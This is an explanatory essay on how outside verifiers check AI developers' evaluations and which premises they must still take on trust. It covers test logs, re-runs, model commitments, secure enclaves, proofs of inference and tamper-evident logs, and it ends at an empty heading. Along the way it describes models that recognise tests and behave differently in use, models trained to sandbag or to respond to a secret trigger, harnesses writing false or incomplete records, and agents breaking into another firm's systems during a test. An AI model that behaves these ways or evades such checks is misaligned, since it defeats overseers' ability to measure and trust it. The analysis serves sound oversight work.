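# What outside verifiers of AI evaluations must still take on the developer's word

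## What an outside verifier checks, and where reliance on the developer begins

An evaluation is a set of tests that measures what an AI model can do or how it tends to behave. The companies that develop the most capable models run evaluations before a release and use the results to argue that the model is safe enough to sell. Because these companies benefit from a favorable result, governments, customers and researchers want someone else to check it. A verifier is a person or body outside the developer that checks the developer's evaluations, also called an evaluator, assessor or auditor in the literature.

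A verifier may get the developer's test records, permission to repeat the tests and, in a few cases, access to the model's internals. The verifier must still take the developer's word for part of what supports the safety claim. Which part depends on how a test works and how its score is used to make a decision.

### From a test score to a safety claim

Researchers typically give an AI system a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) explains. Some tests check for dangerous abilities in fields like hacking or biology, and others for bad behaviour such as lying. A third kind of test assesses the company's safety procedures rather than the model.

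A score depends on several choices. Training keeps changing a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, and the developer occasionally saves a copy, called a checkpoint. The testers choose a checkpoint, write the instructions, decide which tools the model may use (such as a web browser or a program that executes code), and set how many attempts and how much computing time it gets for each task. This effort to draw out the model's best performance is called elicitation, and it can include extra training. Poor elicitation gives a capable model a low score. During the test, software records the checkpoint, the settings, the model's outputs, its tool use and the mark for each task in logs. A re-run repeats the test with either the developer's settings or the verifier's own.

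Verifiers can have different levels of access to the model. With black-box access, a verifier can send inputs and read outputs, much as a customer does. With gray-box access, the verifier can also see part of the model's internals. With white-box access, the verifier can inspect the weights and the computations inside the model.

Developers turn scores into decisions in two stages, according to *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers. First, a capability assessment establishes whether the model crosses a threshold that the company has linked to severe harm, such as substantial help with biological or chemical weapons. If it does, the company then adds safeguards, tests them, and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

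Suppose a developer tests a new model on 50 dangerous tasks that each ask it to break into a practice computer network. The developer's own policy sets the risk threshold at 10 solved tasks, and the model solves 4. The developer publishes the score, states that the model falls below the threshold, and concludes that it may release the model.

To conclude that the score justifies the release, a reader has to accept several premises. The model that solved 4 tasks must be the same model that customers will get. The developer must have reported all its runs, because if it ran the tests six times, with scores between 4 and 12, and published only the 4, the published number would be accurate but misleading. The developer must also have elicited the model's full ability, since the same model with better tools or more attempts might solve 15. The developer's account of the training history must be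 honest, because a model trained to refuse these particular 50 tasks would get a low score that reveals little about how it would do on others. Finally, the safeguards must work, because a model that solves 4 intrusion tasks can do some harm, and the developer is relying on filters and refusals to prevent it.

The last premise is that nothing relevant has changed since the test, which can be false even when the weights stay the same. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) list the parts around a model that shape its behaviour, including its standing instructions, filters, tools and the rules that decide which model handles a request. They warn that a modest change to one of these, such as relaxing a filter, can materially alter the potential for misuse.

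The conclusion is supported only if all six premises hold, so small doubts about each add up. A verifier who is 95 per cent sure of each premise is only about 74 per cent sure of all six if the doubts are independent, and could be as little as 70 per cent sure if they are not.

### What logs, re-runs and deep access can settle

| Premise | Logs | Re-run | Deep access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | Name a checkpoint, in the developer's own records | Shows whether the model on offer scores about the same | Allows a comparison of the tested files with those in use |
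| All runs reported | Show that the runs on record took place | Can suggest that the reported score is an outlier | Opens the systems where other runs may have left traces |
| Full elicitation | Show the prompts, tools and number of attempts | Tries other settings, if the verifier may choose them | Allows extra training and tests with the safeguards off |
| Honest training history | Help only if the developer hands over training logs too | Settles almost nothing | Opens training data and records, but not a run that left no trace there |
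| Working safeguards | Show what the safeguards blocked during the test | Lets the verifier attack them | Lets the verifier switch them off and read their settings |
| No change since the test | Fix the date and the settings of the test | Shows behaviour on the day of the re-run | Allows monitoring for as long as the access lasts |

Logs are easy to provide, but verifiers can overestimate what they prove. Auditing standards distinguish occurrence, meaning that the recorded events happened, from completeness, meaning that every event was recorded. In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao (2026) applies this distinction to the records of AI systems that act through software tools. Zhao points out that no field in a log reveals an event that nobody recorded. Signatures can expose later tampering with an entry, but they can't reveal that an event was never logged.

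Zhao sorts claims about many actions into supported, contradicted and undecidable, which fits the invented case well. One authenticated run that the developer left out would contradict its claim to have reported every run, even if other records were missing. Supporting the claim is much harder, because it requires a second record that covers every run and comes from a different writer. Without that record the claim is undecidable, and the auditor should name the missing record. The writer must be different because a log that the developer's own software produced, and that only the developer could have altered, is not much more independent than the developer's word.

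Re-running a test gives the verifier its own result. The Frontier Model Forum reports that assessors seldom repeat a whole set of tests and more often repeat those whose results are surprising, critical for safety or close to a threshold. Re-runs reveal mistakes in the original test, hidden biases in the scoring method, and models whose answers shift with small changes in a prompt's wording. They require a nearly identical version of the model and complete documentation of the original procedure, which the Forum says is often difficult to achieve. Models also vary from run to run, so if a verifier counts 6 solved tasks where the developer counted 4, the difference doesn't prove that the developer lied.

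A faithful re-run copies the developer's settings, so if those settings held the model back, the re-run does too. The score of 4 then looks solid because two parties obtained it, although neither tried hard enough. To learn anything about full elicitation, a verifier needs both permission to change the settings and time to do it.

Deeper access lets an auditor check more, but the auditor must still rely on the developer for some things. As part of a scheme of assurance levels for audit reports, Brundage and colleagues compare what auditors can detect in engagements of different depth. In a few weeks of mostly black-box work, an auditor can find dangerous capabilities that standard methods reveal and glaring gaps between a company's policies and its documents. The auditor cannot find capabilities that only sophisticated elicitation would reveal, undisclosed training runs, or anything the company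 deliberately hides. Months of work with gray-box access, internal documents and staff interviews can show that a developer selectively reported favourable results. Even then, the auditor has to assume that the areas it sampled are representative and that the company is not actively deceiving it.

White-box access does not solve this problem by itself. The weights are evidence of what the model is now, but they don't record which other models the company trained or which tests it ran and deleted. A verifier needs access to the company's records, computing accounts and staff to find that out.

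### Who the verifiers are, and why developers limit what they see

Outside verifiers are a small group of government bodies, nonprofits and companies. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, both government bodies, have tested models before release. Two nonprofits also test models: METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) assesses frontier models, and SecureBio tests their abilities in biology. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names both nonprofits and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators of Anthropic's models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI signed agreements in November 2026 with METR and three other research organisations, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Some evaluators now work inside the AI companies.

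Outside evaluations typically happen when a company opts in or pays for them, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), which concludes that the practice relies on the goodwill of a few firms. The developer usually decides who gets access and in what form, according to earlier research cited in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026). Some assessments labeled "external" are really hybrids. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes cases in which the developer chose the assessor, paid for the work, set its scope and could sometimes veto publication of bad results.

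Outside evaluators tend to work under restrictive terms. Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, most had only the access of an ordinary user. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, also cite limited information and short deadlines, and note that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means. For SecureBio's work on OpenAI's Astra model, NPR reports, the two sides agreed on five business days before the public release, but SecureBio got four. A standard that several evaluation organisations have adopted states that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

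The timing of a test also limits what it can cover. Until recently, outsiders often tested the final checkpoint shortly before release. Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that some of the worst risks arise earlier, while the company is using the model internally. Its example is the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during a test. An evaluation of the final checkpoint could not have caught this. Apollo Research offers embedded evaluation and so has an interest in this conclusion, but its point about timing holds regardless.

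Developers have several reasons to withhold information from verifiers. Anthropic states that some information relevant to its safety work could help malicious actors and that some is commercially sensitive, such as details of its computing power and training. A detailed description of a safeguard can help somebody get around it. Weights are valuable and portable, and a thief can run the model without the company's filters. At least two frontier AI companies have already had research secrets stolen, according to Brundage and colleagues. They also mention privacy law, export controls that may restrict which foreign nationals can see certain material, and the worry that an auditor with several AI companies as clients will carry information from one to another. Because of such concerns, the Frontier Model Forum advises giving assessors "only the minimum information necessary" and protecting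 training data and weights.

These reasons support controlling access more strongly than they support denying it. Companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors and potential buyers under strict terms. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that academics agree secure facilities and procedures can make deeper access possible, but that what has been put into practice falls short of what such infrastructure could do. Brundage and colleagues describe one trial in which Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute used protected hardware to keep the model confidential from the test's owner and the test confidential from the model's owner. So far the method has worked only on small systems that are not in commercial use.

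The Forum also says that outside checks can help to confirm a safety claim but "are not the only measure for doing so", and that they complement internal safety work without replacing it. This position is convenient for the Forum, which speaks for the companies under examination, but it is partly right. Internal teams know their systems better than any visitor, and a verifier with four days cannot do the work of a permanent safety team. However, internal work cannot provide independence, because a company weighs its own caution against its release date and would run any additional internal tests itself.

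### Residual trust and its causes

Residual trust consists of the premises that a conclusion needs but for which the verifier has no evidence independent of the developer. A premise can belong to residual trust even if it is true and the developer is honest. In the invented case, a verifier that received only the logs of one run and repeated the test has evidence for the score, but it still relies on the developer's word for the training history and for the claim that there were no other runs.

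A premise can remain unverified because the developer refused access, for example when a verifier asks to search the company's database of test runs and the company declines. In such cases the evidence exists, and the developer chooses not to show it. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that, under its arrangement with Apollo Research, OpenAI can withhold information for reasons of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property, and chooses which employees the assessors may interview. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw an adverse inference when a developer refuses access without adequate justification, as established auditing practice allows.

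Keeping material confidential from the public is different from refusing to show it to a verifier, although refusals are often worded as confidentiality. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that METR may publish its findings without Anthropic's approval, subject to limited redactions for customer data, privileged information and certain details of model architecture. The public relies on METR for a withheld passage if METR has read it, but if METR has seen only a summary, everyone relies on Anthropic. For any confidential document, it therefore matters whether someone outside the company has read it in full.

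Some claims cannot be fully verified even when the developer cooperates completely, because they assert that something did not happen or that a record is complete. Examples are "We ran no other tests" and "we did no further training." No document can prove such claims, since documents show only what happened. A verifier can look for traces of undisclosed tests or training in records that the company would find hard to falsify, such as accounts of where its computing power went, and each search that finds none makes the claim more credible. Brundage and colleagues consider such accounting technically difficult, and expect that auditors will have to take claims about computing power on trust in all but the most demanding audits.

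Sometimes nobody, including the developer, knows whether a test result will hold in real use. Success on 50 practice networks may or may not predict success against a real company with a security team. Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to make test results informative outside the specific settings of the test. Models may also recognize that they are being tested. Apollo Research (2026) warned in May that a model capable of both deception and such recognition could look benign under evaluation and behave differently in use. Even full access to the developer's files would not settle either question. Tests still have some value, and Mallen also sees fairly strong evidence that current systems do not game their tasks for the sake of some very long-term goal.

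This last gap is scientific uncertainty, and calling it a matter of trust wrongly blames the developer. Trust in a developer makes sense only for facts that the developer is in a position to know. A critic who faults a company for not proving that its model will never behave differently in use is asking for something no laboratory can deliver. Confusing uncertainty with trust can also help the company. When researchers complained that assessors could talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI had approved in advance, OpenAI replied that no standards for such evaluations exist yet, as Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports. The company added that assessors may ask to speak to others. The field does lack standards, but OpenAI itself decided which employees to approve.

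Both kinds of doubt can apply to a single premise, most clearly the premise that the model was fully elicited. The developer knows, and can document, how many attempts it allowed, which tools it provided and whether it tried extra training. If it doesn't disclose these facts, the reader is relying on its word. But even the developer doesn't know how many of the 50 tasks the model would solve under the best elicitation anyone could devise.

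## Whether the model tested is the model in use

A low score on a test of dangerous abilities supports a release only if customers then get the model that was tested. Outsiders can't check this, because when a model is hosted they see only the text it returns. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, a paper on cryptographic proofs from the company MoonMath.ai, points out that a client of such a service cannot tell which model wrote an answer, whether the provider compressed the model more than it advertised, or whether it cut the answer short. Evaluators with black-box access have nearly the same problem, since the developer chose both the address they send prompts to and the model name on the answers.

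### How the two can differ

Developers often keep training a model until shortly before its release, so an evaluator may have tested an earlier checkpoint than the one released. Developers may also compress the weights after the test through quantization, which stores each weight in, say, 4 or 8 bits instead of 16. This makes the model cheaper to run but changes some of its answers. Even if the weights stay the same, the developer may change the parts around them, such as the filters or the system prompt (the model's standing instructions). At busy times, a provider may route some customers to a smaller model under the same name. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, lists other possible changes: skipped layers, shortened conversations, smaller reasoning budgets and the reuse of stored answers to similar earlier questions.

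Each item on Song's list saves the provider money, and most of this research is about customers who pay for a strong model and get a weak one. A safety verifier also has to worry about the opposite. In the invented case of the 50 hacking tasks, a product with a larger reasoning budget than the test allowed, or with a looser filter, could be more dangerous than the model the verifier tested. This can happen without anyone lying, because one team runs the tests and another tunes the product for speed and cost, and the second team may never ask whether its changes invalidate the first team's result.

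The best-known case in which the tested model differed from the released one is Meta's Llama 4, which came out in April 2025. Meta advertised a second-place score of 1417 for Llama 4 Maverick on LMArena, a public leaderboard where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Meta's announcement described the entry as an "experimental chat version", and the weights Meta offered for download were for a different version. LMArena then said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the entry to appeal to human voters. LMArena also changed its rules and added the released version, which ranked around 32nd.

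Meta had disclosed that the entry was experimental, but anyone who saw only the ranking would have credited it to the released model. Outsiders could settle the matter within days because they could run the released weights, but a closed model has no released weights to run. The leaderboard also measured popularity, so a developer would want the tested version to do better than the product. When a test checks whether a model has reached a capability threshold, the developer gains if the tested version does worse, and the public would have little reason to notice.

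### Commitments to the weights

Before anyone can check that two models are the same, somebody has to define what "the model" is. A commitment does this with a hash function, a procedure that turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. The input is the model's weights, which may take up hundreds of gigabytes. Changing a single bit of the file changes the string completely, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same string. The method depends on this last point, a mathematical assumption that cryptographers also rely on for much else.

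The usual way to commit to a large file is with a Merkle tree. The developer cuts the file into blocks, hashes each block, and then hashes the results together in pairs until one value, the root, remains. The developer can later show that a block belongs to the committed file without revealing the rest. Solberg's system commits to a model's weights with such a root, and if the model is openly published, anyone with a copy can recompute it.

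A root published on a website does not show which model a server is running, however. If the developer publishes the root on the day of the test, an auditor who later gets into the production system can hash the files there and compare. If the developer instead does the hashing both times and reports that the roots match, the verifier has only the developer's word. The verifier also needs to know that the published root belongs to the tested model. Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, makes this point about customers, who must get a model's identifier from a trusted party that vouches for it. In a safety evaluation, the evaluator is the natural party to vouch for the root, provided that it computed the root from the files it tested.

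Even a harmless conversion of the weights from 16 to 8 bits produces an entirely different commitment, so a developer that tests one format and serves another needs two commitments, plus evidence that the two versions behave alike. A commitment covers only what went into it, so a commitment to the weights leaves out the system prompt. Song therefore has the provider also commit to its hidden prompts, number formats and rule for choosing words.

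### Comparing the answers

Verifiers can also check for a substitution without the developer's help. During the evaluation, they send a set of prompts to the test model and save the answers. After the release, they send the same prompts to the public service from an ordinary customer account. Language models choose their words partly at random, so one model gives different answers to the same prompt, and verifiers need several answers to each prompt from both the test model and the public service. They then use a statistical test to calculate the probability that a single model would produce two sets of answers as different as these.

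In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) test whether a model has changed by comparing the texts of its answers. With an average of 10 answers per prompt and a fairly simple comparison, their test reached a median power of 77.4 per cent against a range of alterations. Power is the chance that the test detects a real change, so in the median case it missed the change almost a quarter of the time. They then tried the test on 31 commercial services that offered Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven of them gave answers that differed from those of the weights Meta had published.

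A difference of this kind could come from compression, a new system prompt, a software bug or a different model, and the verifier would have to ask which. The method also assumes that the first set of answers came from the model the developer wants to vouch for, and that the provider does not recognise the prompts and treat them specially.

Later work has been more critical of text comparison. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested several methods against providers who compress the model, replace it on only some requests, or try to evade known benchmarks. Methods that look only at text did poorly against subtle or adaptive substitutions. Log probabilities, the model's numerical scores for each possible next word, gave stronger evidence, but many services don't release them. Song cites both papers for the view that nobody can detect substitution from the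 text alone when the provider does it rarely enough.

If the provider sends one request in ten to another model, the average difference between the two sets of answers is a tenth of what it would be if every request went to that model. A test that compares averages then needs roughly a hundred times as many answers to detect the difference, or about 1,000 per prompt instead of 10. The extra requests cost money, and the provider can easily spot a customer who asks the same question 1,000 times.

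A verifier who holds the weights can do much better, because it can recompute what the server should have computed. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) has the server save a compact fingerprint of the model's activations (its intermediate numbers) as it writes, using 258 bytes for every 32 tokens (word fragments). The verifier runs the same text through its own copy of the model and compares the results. In the paper's own experiments, this caught every change of model, prompt or numerical precision without a false alarm. In *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), the verifier reuses the random seed that the server used to pick its words. This method could tell a 4-bit model from the original almost perfectly within 300 tokens.

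These detection rates are far better than those of text comparison, but they depend on access that few outsiders have. Song objects that the verifier needs the weights, the full unencrypted conversation and the seed, none of which a customer of a closed model gets. An auditor with white-box access might get all three. For such an auditor, recomputing a sample of production answers may take the fewest resources of any good check available.

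### Secure enclaves and hardware attestation

A secure enclave, also called a trusted execution environment, is a part of a computer that the chip isolates from the rest of the machine. Neither the operating system nor the cloud company's management software can read its memory. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) explains how outsiders can learn what is running inside. When the enclave starts, the chip hashes the code and configuration that it loads, producing a value called the measurement. The chip then signs a message containing the measurement, called the hardware attestation.

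The recipient checks that the signature traces back to the chip manufacturer's certificates, that the measurement matches an entry on a reference list of approved software, and that the message contains a random number the recipient has just sent. Without that number, the operator could replay an old message from when it was running the right program.

Tinfoil (2026), a company that sells enclave hosting, describes how an evaluation can run inside an enclave. The auditor brings the questions and testing code, the lab brings its weights and the software that runs them, and both sides agree in advance on what will run. The weights never leave the enclave, and the auditor takes away only the results. Tinfoil worked on this with Alejandro Tlaie Boria of Pour Demain, an AI policy think tank in Brussels. The account is the vendor's own, but the design addresses one of the main reasons developers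 give for refusing access, the fear that their weights will leak.

An evaluation in an enclave ties a score to particular weights, but doesn't establish that the product uses those weights. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, propose having enclaves show that the code and weights are the same during evaluation as in deployment. This requires the developer to run its commercial service in enclaves too. Bicakci describes a precedent, a Microsoft service that runs a language model in a protected virtual machine and publishes a policy naming the approved versions of the model, the software and the system prompt. Anthropic has taken part in research on similar servers, which its *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* presents as a way to protect its weights and its users' data.

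Attestation has practical advantages over the other methods. It can cover the system prompt and filters as well as the weights, it lets the model run in its normal arithmetic, and it works for long conversations. Developers also have reasons to want it. The report on *AViD Workshop 2026* notes that proof of which model is running would help a company detect tampering by its own insiders.

The verifier has to accept several assumptions in return. The measurement covers only what the chip loaded at the start, so it stays the same if the approved program later loads a different model's weights from a disk. Somebody independent has to read the program to rule this out. The verifier must also trust the chip maker. According to Song, this means trusting the secret keys from which all signatures derive, the firmware, and the chip's resistance to side channels, which are leaks through things like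 timing or power use. Song adds that the method ties everyone to particular chips and doesn't extend to Google's TPU or Amazon's Trainium AI chips.

Nvidia's stated protection for its H100 chip excludes sophisticated physical attacks, according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, a company blog post. But the developer under examination, or a cloud company that earns money from that developer, has physical access to the machine. Scher and Thiergart doubted in 2024 that existing AI chips were secure enough against well-resourced states. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose sealing each AI chip in an enclosure with a second processor that watches it, and wiping the signing keys if anyone tampers with the seal. The design still has unsolved technical problems, and all parties would have to monitor the enclosures' supply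 chain. Existing chips may well be enough for a commercial audit, since a company would have to break its own supplier's hardware to cheat, but two rival governments would need stronger protection.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of inference

Cryptographic proofs can remove any need to trust the chip maker. Inference means running a trained model to get an answer, and a proof of inference is a file that shows mathematically that a particular model gave a particular answer. Solberg writes the claim as y = F(W, x, r), where W is the weights, which the provider has fixed by a public commitment, x is the prompt, r is a random seed that the provider did not choose, and y is the answer. A checking program takes the commitment, the prompt, the answer and the proof, and either accepts or rejects the proof. A zero-knowledge proof also reveals nothing about the weights except that the claim is true.

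To produce the file, the provider records the intermediate numbers of the computation, and its software turns each step into equations that hold only if the step is correct. The checker combines these equations into polynomials and tests them at random points, because checking each equation separately would take as long as running the model. Two different polynomials of low degree agree at very few points, so a random test will almost certainly expose any number the provider has altered. For Sable, Solberg bounds the error of the interactive proof at 2⁻¹⁰³ per round, about one in 10³¹, under the usual cryptographic assumptions.

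Most of the practical difficulty arises because the equations use whole numbers, while ordinary servers use floating-point arithmetic. Floating-point arithmetic rounds after each operation, so the result depends on the order in which the chip adds numbers. The same prompt can therefore produce slightly different numbers depending on how many other customers the server is handling. The provider must first convert the model into an integer version with exact rounding rules, and the proof applies to that version.

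Until recently, such proofs required too much computation to be practical for large models. In the preprint of their paper on activation fingerprints, Ong and colleagues estimated that an earlier system would take about 23 days to prove a reply of 2,000 tokens. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026), relying on a result from 2024, still described such proofs as thousands of times slower than running the model. In April 2026, Bicakci called them computationally prohibitive for models with tens of billions of parameters.

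Anthropic published a much faster system, FlashProve, on 2 November 2026 in *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (Rinberg, Allain and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic's Frontier Red Team built it with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare and released the code, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). They tested it on a version of Llama 4 Maverick whose weights a third party had compressed to 4 bits. Maverick is a mixture-of-experts model, so it uses only part of its network for each token, about 17 billion of its 400 billion parameters. An earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model, according to a comparison by Anthropic cited in Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). At its reported speed,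 FlashProve takes about nine seconds.

Sable appeared in the same month. The FlashProve figures below come from Help Net Security and Solberg, and the Sable figures come from Solberg, who has a stake in the comparison.

| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model proved | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | Two models with about 32 billion parameters |
| Hardware | One H100 chip | One RTX PRO 6000 chip |
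| Longest text | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Speed | About 110 tokens a second | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds (Qwen2.5-32B) |
| Cost against running the model | 72 to 94 times the chip time of a standard 8-bit server | 41 to 50 times the time of its own integer server |
| Size of a proof | About 19 MB for 1,024 tokens | About 135 MiB for 4,096 tokens |
| Time to check a proof | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, 21 on one | 19 seconds on one processor core |
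| Tokens checked | One by default, all as an option | Every token of the reply |
| Random choice of words | Not checked | Checked |
| Weights hidden | Yes | No |

FlashProve also needs about 39 minutes to commit to a model, and one commitment covers roughly 16 million requests. Ticong notes that Anthropic measured the overhead against prompt processing alone. On that basis, proving one request in a thousand would add 7 to 9 per cent to the chip time a provider spends reading prompts, and proving every request would multiply that time many times over. Companies could therefore prove a sample of their requests, but could hardly prove all of them.

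The short texts are a more serious limit for safety work. A model that tries to break into a practice network reads files, runs commands and studies the results, which soon takes it past 1,024 tokens. FlashProve could not cover most of the invented developer's 50 tasks from beginning to end. By default it also checks only one token, the one the integer model ranks highest after a given text. Solberg points out that if a provider cuts a reply short, FlashProve accepts it as a shorter reply.

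Ordinary replies also match the system poorly. According to Ticong, the researchers scored 192 stored replies from conventional servers, and none matched the integer model's first choice at every token. Small differences can explain much of this. Solberg reports that the two versions disagreed about the best next token at 6.8 and 9.4 per cent of positions on two sets of text. If the disagreements were independent, even at the lower rate a 100-token reply would have less than a one in a thousand chance of matching throughout. FlashProve therefore offers a looser rule, which accepts tokens that the integer model ranks somewhat lower. Ticong warns that a pass under this rule depends on the limits chosen and does not establish how the text was produced.

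A provider could avoid the mismatch by serving the integer version to everyone, which is what Solberg has in mind, but that version is somewhat worse. The integer version of Qwen2.5-32B picks the same best next token as the original at 86.3 per cent of positions, and its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, is 8.3 per cent higher. On standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, the integer versions of two Qwen3 models scored less than 2 points lower than the originals. For a verifier, the integer version therefore counts as a different model. If the evaluation used the ordinary version and the proofs cover the integer one, somebody still has to show that the two have the same dangerous abilities.

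Song, by contrast, leaves the normal server unchanged. In FlashProve-Next, the server records its work as it runs, and the provider later proves a random sample of the steps, allowing for rounding. At the default setting, a provider could skip just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the tokens, and pass every time. Lowering this limit from a half to a tenth raises the number of samples from 315 to 2,073 and multiplies the proving work by about 6.6. Song chose the default to catch crude substitutions, such as sending a whole request to a cheaper model, which would make nearly every step incorrect. So far Song has mostly produced proofs for small models, and part of the argument that the faster version hides the weights is unfinished.

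The systems also differ in what they reveal about a model. Solberg calculates that about 20,000 Sable proofs would reveal a closed model's weights, and recommends Sable in its present form for open models. FlashProve hides the weights but not the architecture, and Infobae reports Anthropic's warning that the time it takes to generate a proof might leak information about the weights. UA.News' *Anthropic develops FlashProve to verify AI responses*, relaying TechCrunch, reports no plans by Anthropic or any other lab to adopt FlashProve, and Ticong found that the code's documentation describes it as an unmaintained research artifact.

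### What survives a perfect proof

One use that Anthropic proposes for FlashProve, according to Infobae, is to let independent evaluators confirm that the model they test is the one offered to the public. Even if engineers removed all of the limits above, so that proofs were exact, took little compute and could cover a conversation of any length, evaluators could confirm this only for requests for which someone had generated a proof.

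If the provider knows in advance which requests will be checked, it can send those to the tested model and the rest to another. The verifier should therefore choose requests at random after the answers have been sent. If the provider diverts 1 request in 100 to an untested model, 100 random proofs have about a 63 per cent chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of catching at least one diversion, and 299 proofs have a 95 per cent chance. At FlashProve's present speed, an H100 would need about 45 minutes to prove 299 requests of 1,024 tokens each, which is practical. But the verifier must choose from a complete list of requests, and the provider keeps that list. Tamper-evident logs and records of computing power used can help show whether it is complete.

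Internal use is harder to verify. A company's own researchers can run the model without its filters, or run a newer one that no outsider has tested, and they have no reason to make themselves prove which model they are using. Scher and Thiergart say that monitoring all copies of a deployed model is difficult, because somebody would have to know every place where it runs. They suggest securing the weights inside a particular data centre and monitoring that centre closely. This goes far beyond what evaluators now do at AI companies.

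Safeguards can also fall outside the proof. Filters are often separate models that read the request or the answer, and Song leaves such classifiers out of the first version of FlashProve-Next unless the provider commits to each one separately. The main model could therefore be the one tested while the filter that made it acceptable is turned off. Attestation can cover the filter too, if the filter runs inside the enclave and is included in the measurement.

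Proofs also cover only the finished weights, not how the developer produced them. If the developer had trained the model to fail the 50 hacking tasks, or to behave differently when given a secret phrase, every proof would still pass, because the tested model and the product would be the same. Petrie and colleagues consider it a very difficult open problem to make evaluations robust against models trained to underperform. Their hardware could in principle check that no such training took place, but they expect this to be very hard to do while keeping the training private.

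Finally, the verifier has to trust whoever wrote the proof software. FlashProve's developers used Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks mathematical proofs, to show that the protocol accepts only true claims. Help Net Security reports that the system exists in three versions (the paper, the protocol in Lean and the code that runs) and that Anthropic does not promise they agree. Somebody has to read the Lean statements by hand to check whether they do. The fast checking program, written in C++, has no formal guarantee, although it agreed with a slower one in Lean on every test proof.

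Trusting FlashProve's code is better than trusting a developer's statement, because anyone can inspect the code for flaws. Still, an evaluator that used FlashProve to check Anthropic's models would be relying on Anthropic's own program. The evaluator can reduce that dependence by writing its own checker from the public specification and comparing it with the Lean version.

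## Whether the records shown are complete

A verifier who picks requests at random needs a complete list to pick from, but the developer keeps that list. The same problem affects the test logs, incident reports and lists of models that a developer hands over. A statement such as "these are all our test runs" is a completeness claim, a claim that nothing relevant is missing.

### What a tamper-evident log proves

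A tamper-evident log exposes later changes to its entries. The simplest design is a hash chain. The logging software writes the first entry and computes its hash, the same kind of fingerprint a developer can use to commit to a model's weights. It copies this hash into the second entry, hashes that entry, copies the result into the third, and so on. If someone later edits the second entry so that a run with 12 solved tasks shows only 4, the entry's hash changes and no longer matches the copy in the third.

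The developer can hide the edit by recomputing every later hash, which takes very little time. Outsiders can detect this if the developer regularly sends the latest hash, for example every evening, to a party it does not control, such as the auditor or a public timestamping service. If the developer later changes an entry made before one of these checkpoints, its hash for that evening will no longer match the one the outside party holds. The developer can still change anything it wrote since the last checkpoint, so hourly checkpoints protect more than weekly ones.

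A Merkle tree can protect a whole batch of entries in the same way, with its root as the checkpoint. Showing that one entry belongs to a batch of a million takes about 20 hashes. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes a system for AI agents that combines a hash chain with Merkle trees and publishes the checkpoints on a blockchain. The system also encrypts the contents, so that the operator can disclose single events.

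Few systems protect their logs against tampering. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) grades logs as unprotected, append-only, hash-chained or signed, and reports tamper-evident or cryptographically protected records in only two of the approaches it surveyed. Even a signed log can be incomplete, and *Agent Flight Recorder* explicitly excludes completeness from its design goals. If the hypothetical developer runs its 50 hacking tasks on a machine that doesn't write to the log, the log will omit those runs, but its hash chain will stay intact and every checkpoint will match.

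Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, tested whether a hash chain would expose false records written by a harness, the program that runs an AI agent and usually also records what it did. They added a hash chain to aider, a coding harness, and made aider write false records in 28 runs. In half the runs, aider left out the model's reply, and in the other half it added a sentence the model never produced. The chain verified in all 28 runs because aider had computed the hashes from the false records.

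Dai and colleagues' result for an unmodified harness matters more in practice. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, dropped material from its records in 19 of 28 runs with one model. When the model sent several tool calls in one reply, the harness rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. The omissions were unintentional and the records looked orderly, so an honest developer could hand over an incomplete log without knowing it, and a verifier searching it for attempts to break the rules could miss one. Such gaps were fairly rare overall. The researchers judged that 33 of 365 unaltered records would mislead a reader, and nearly all of those came from SWE-agent.

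### A record that somebody else writes

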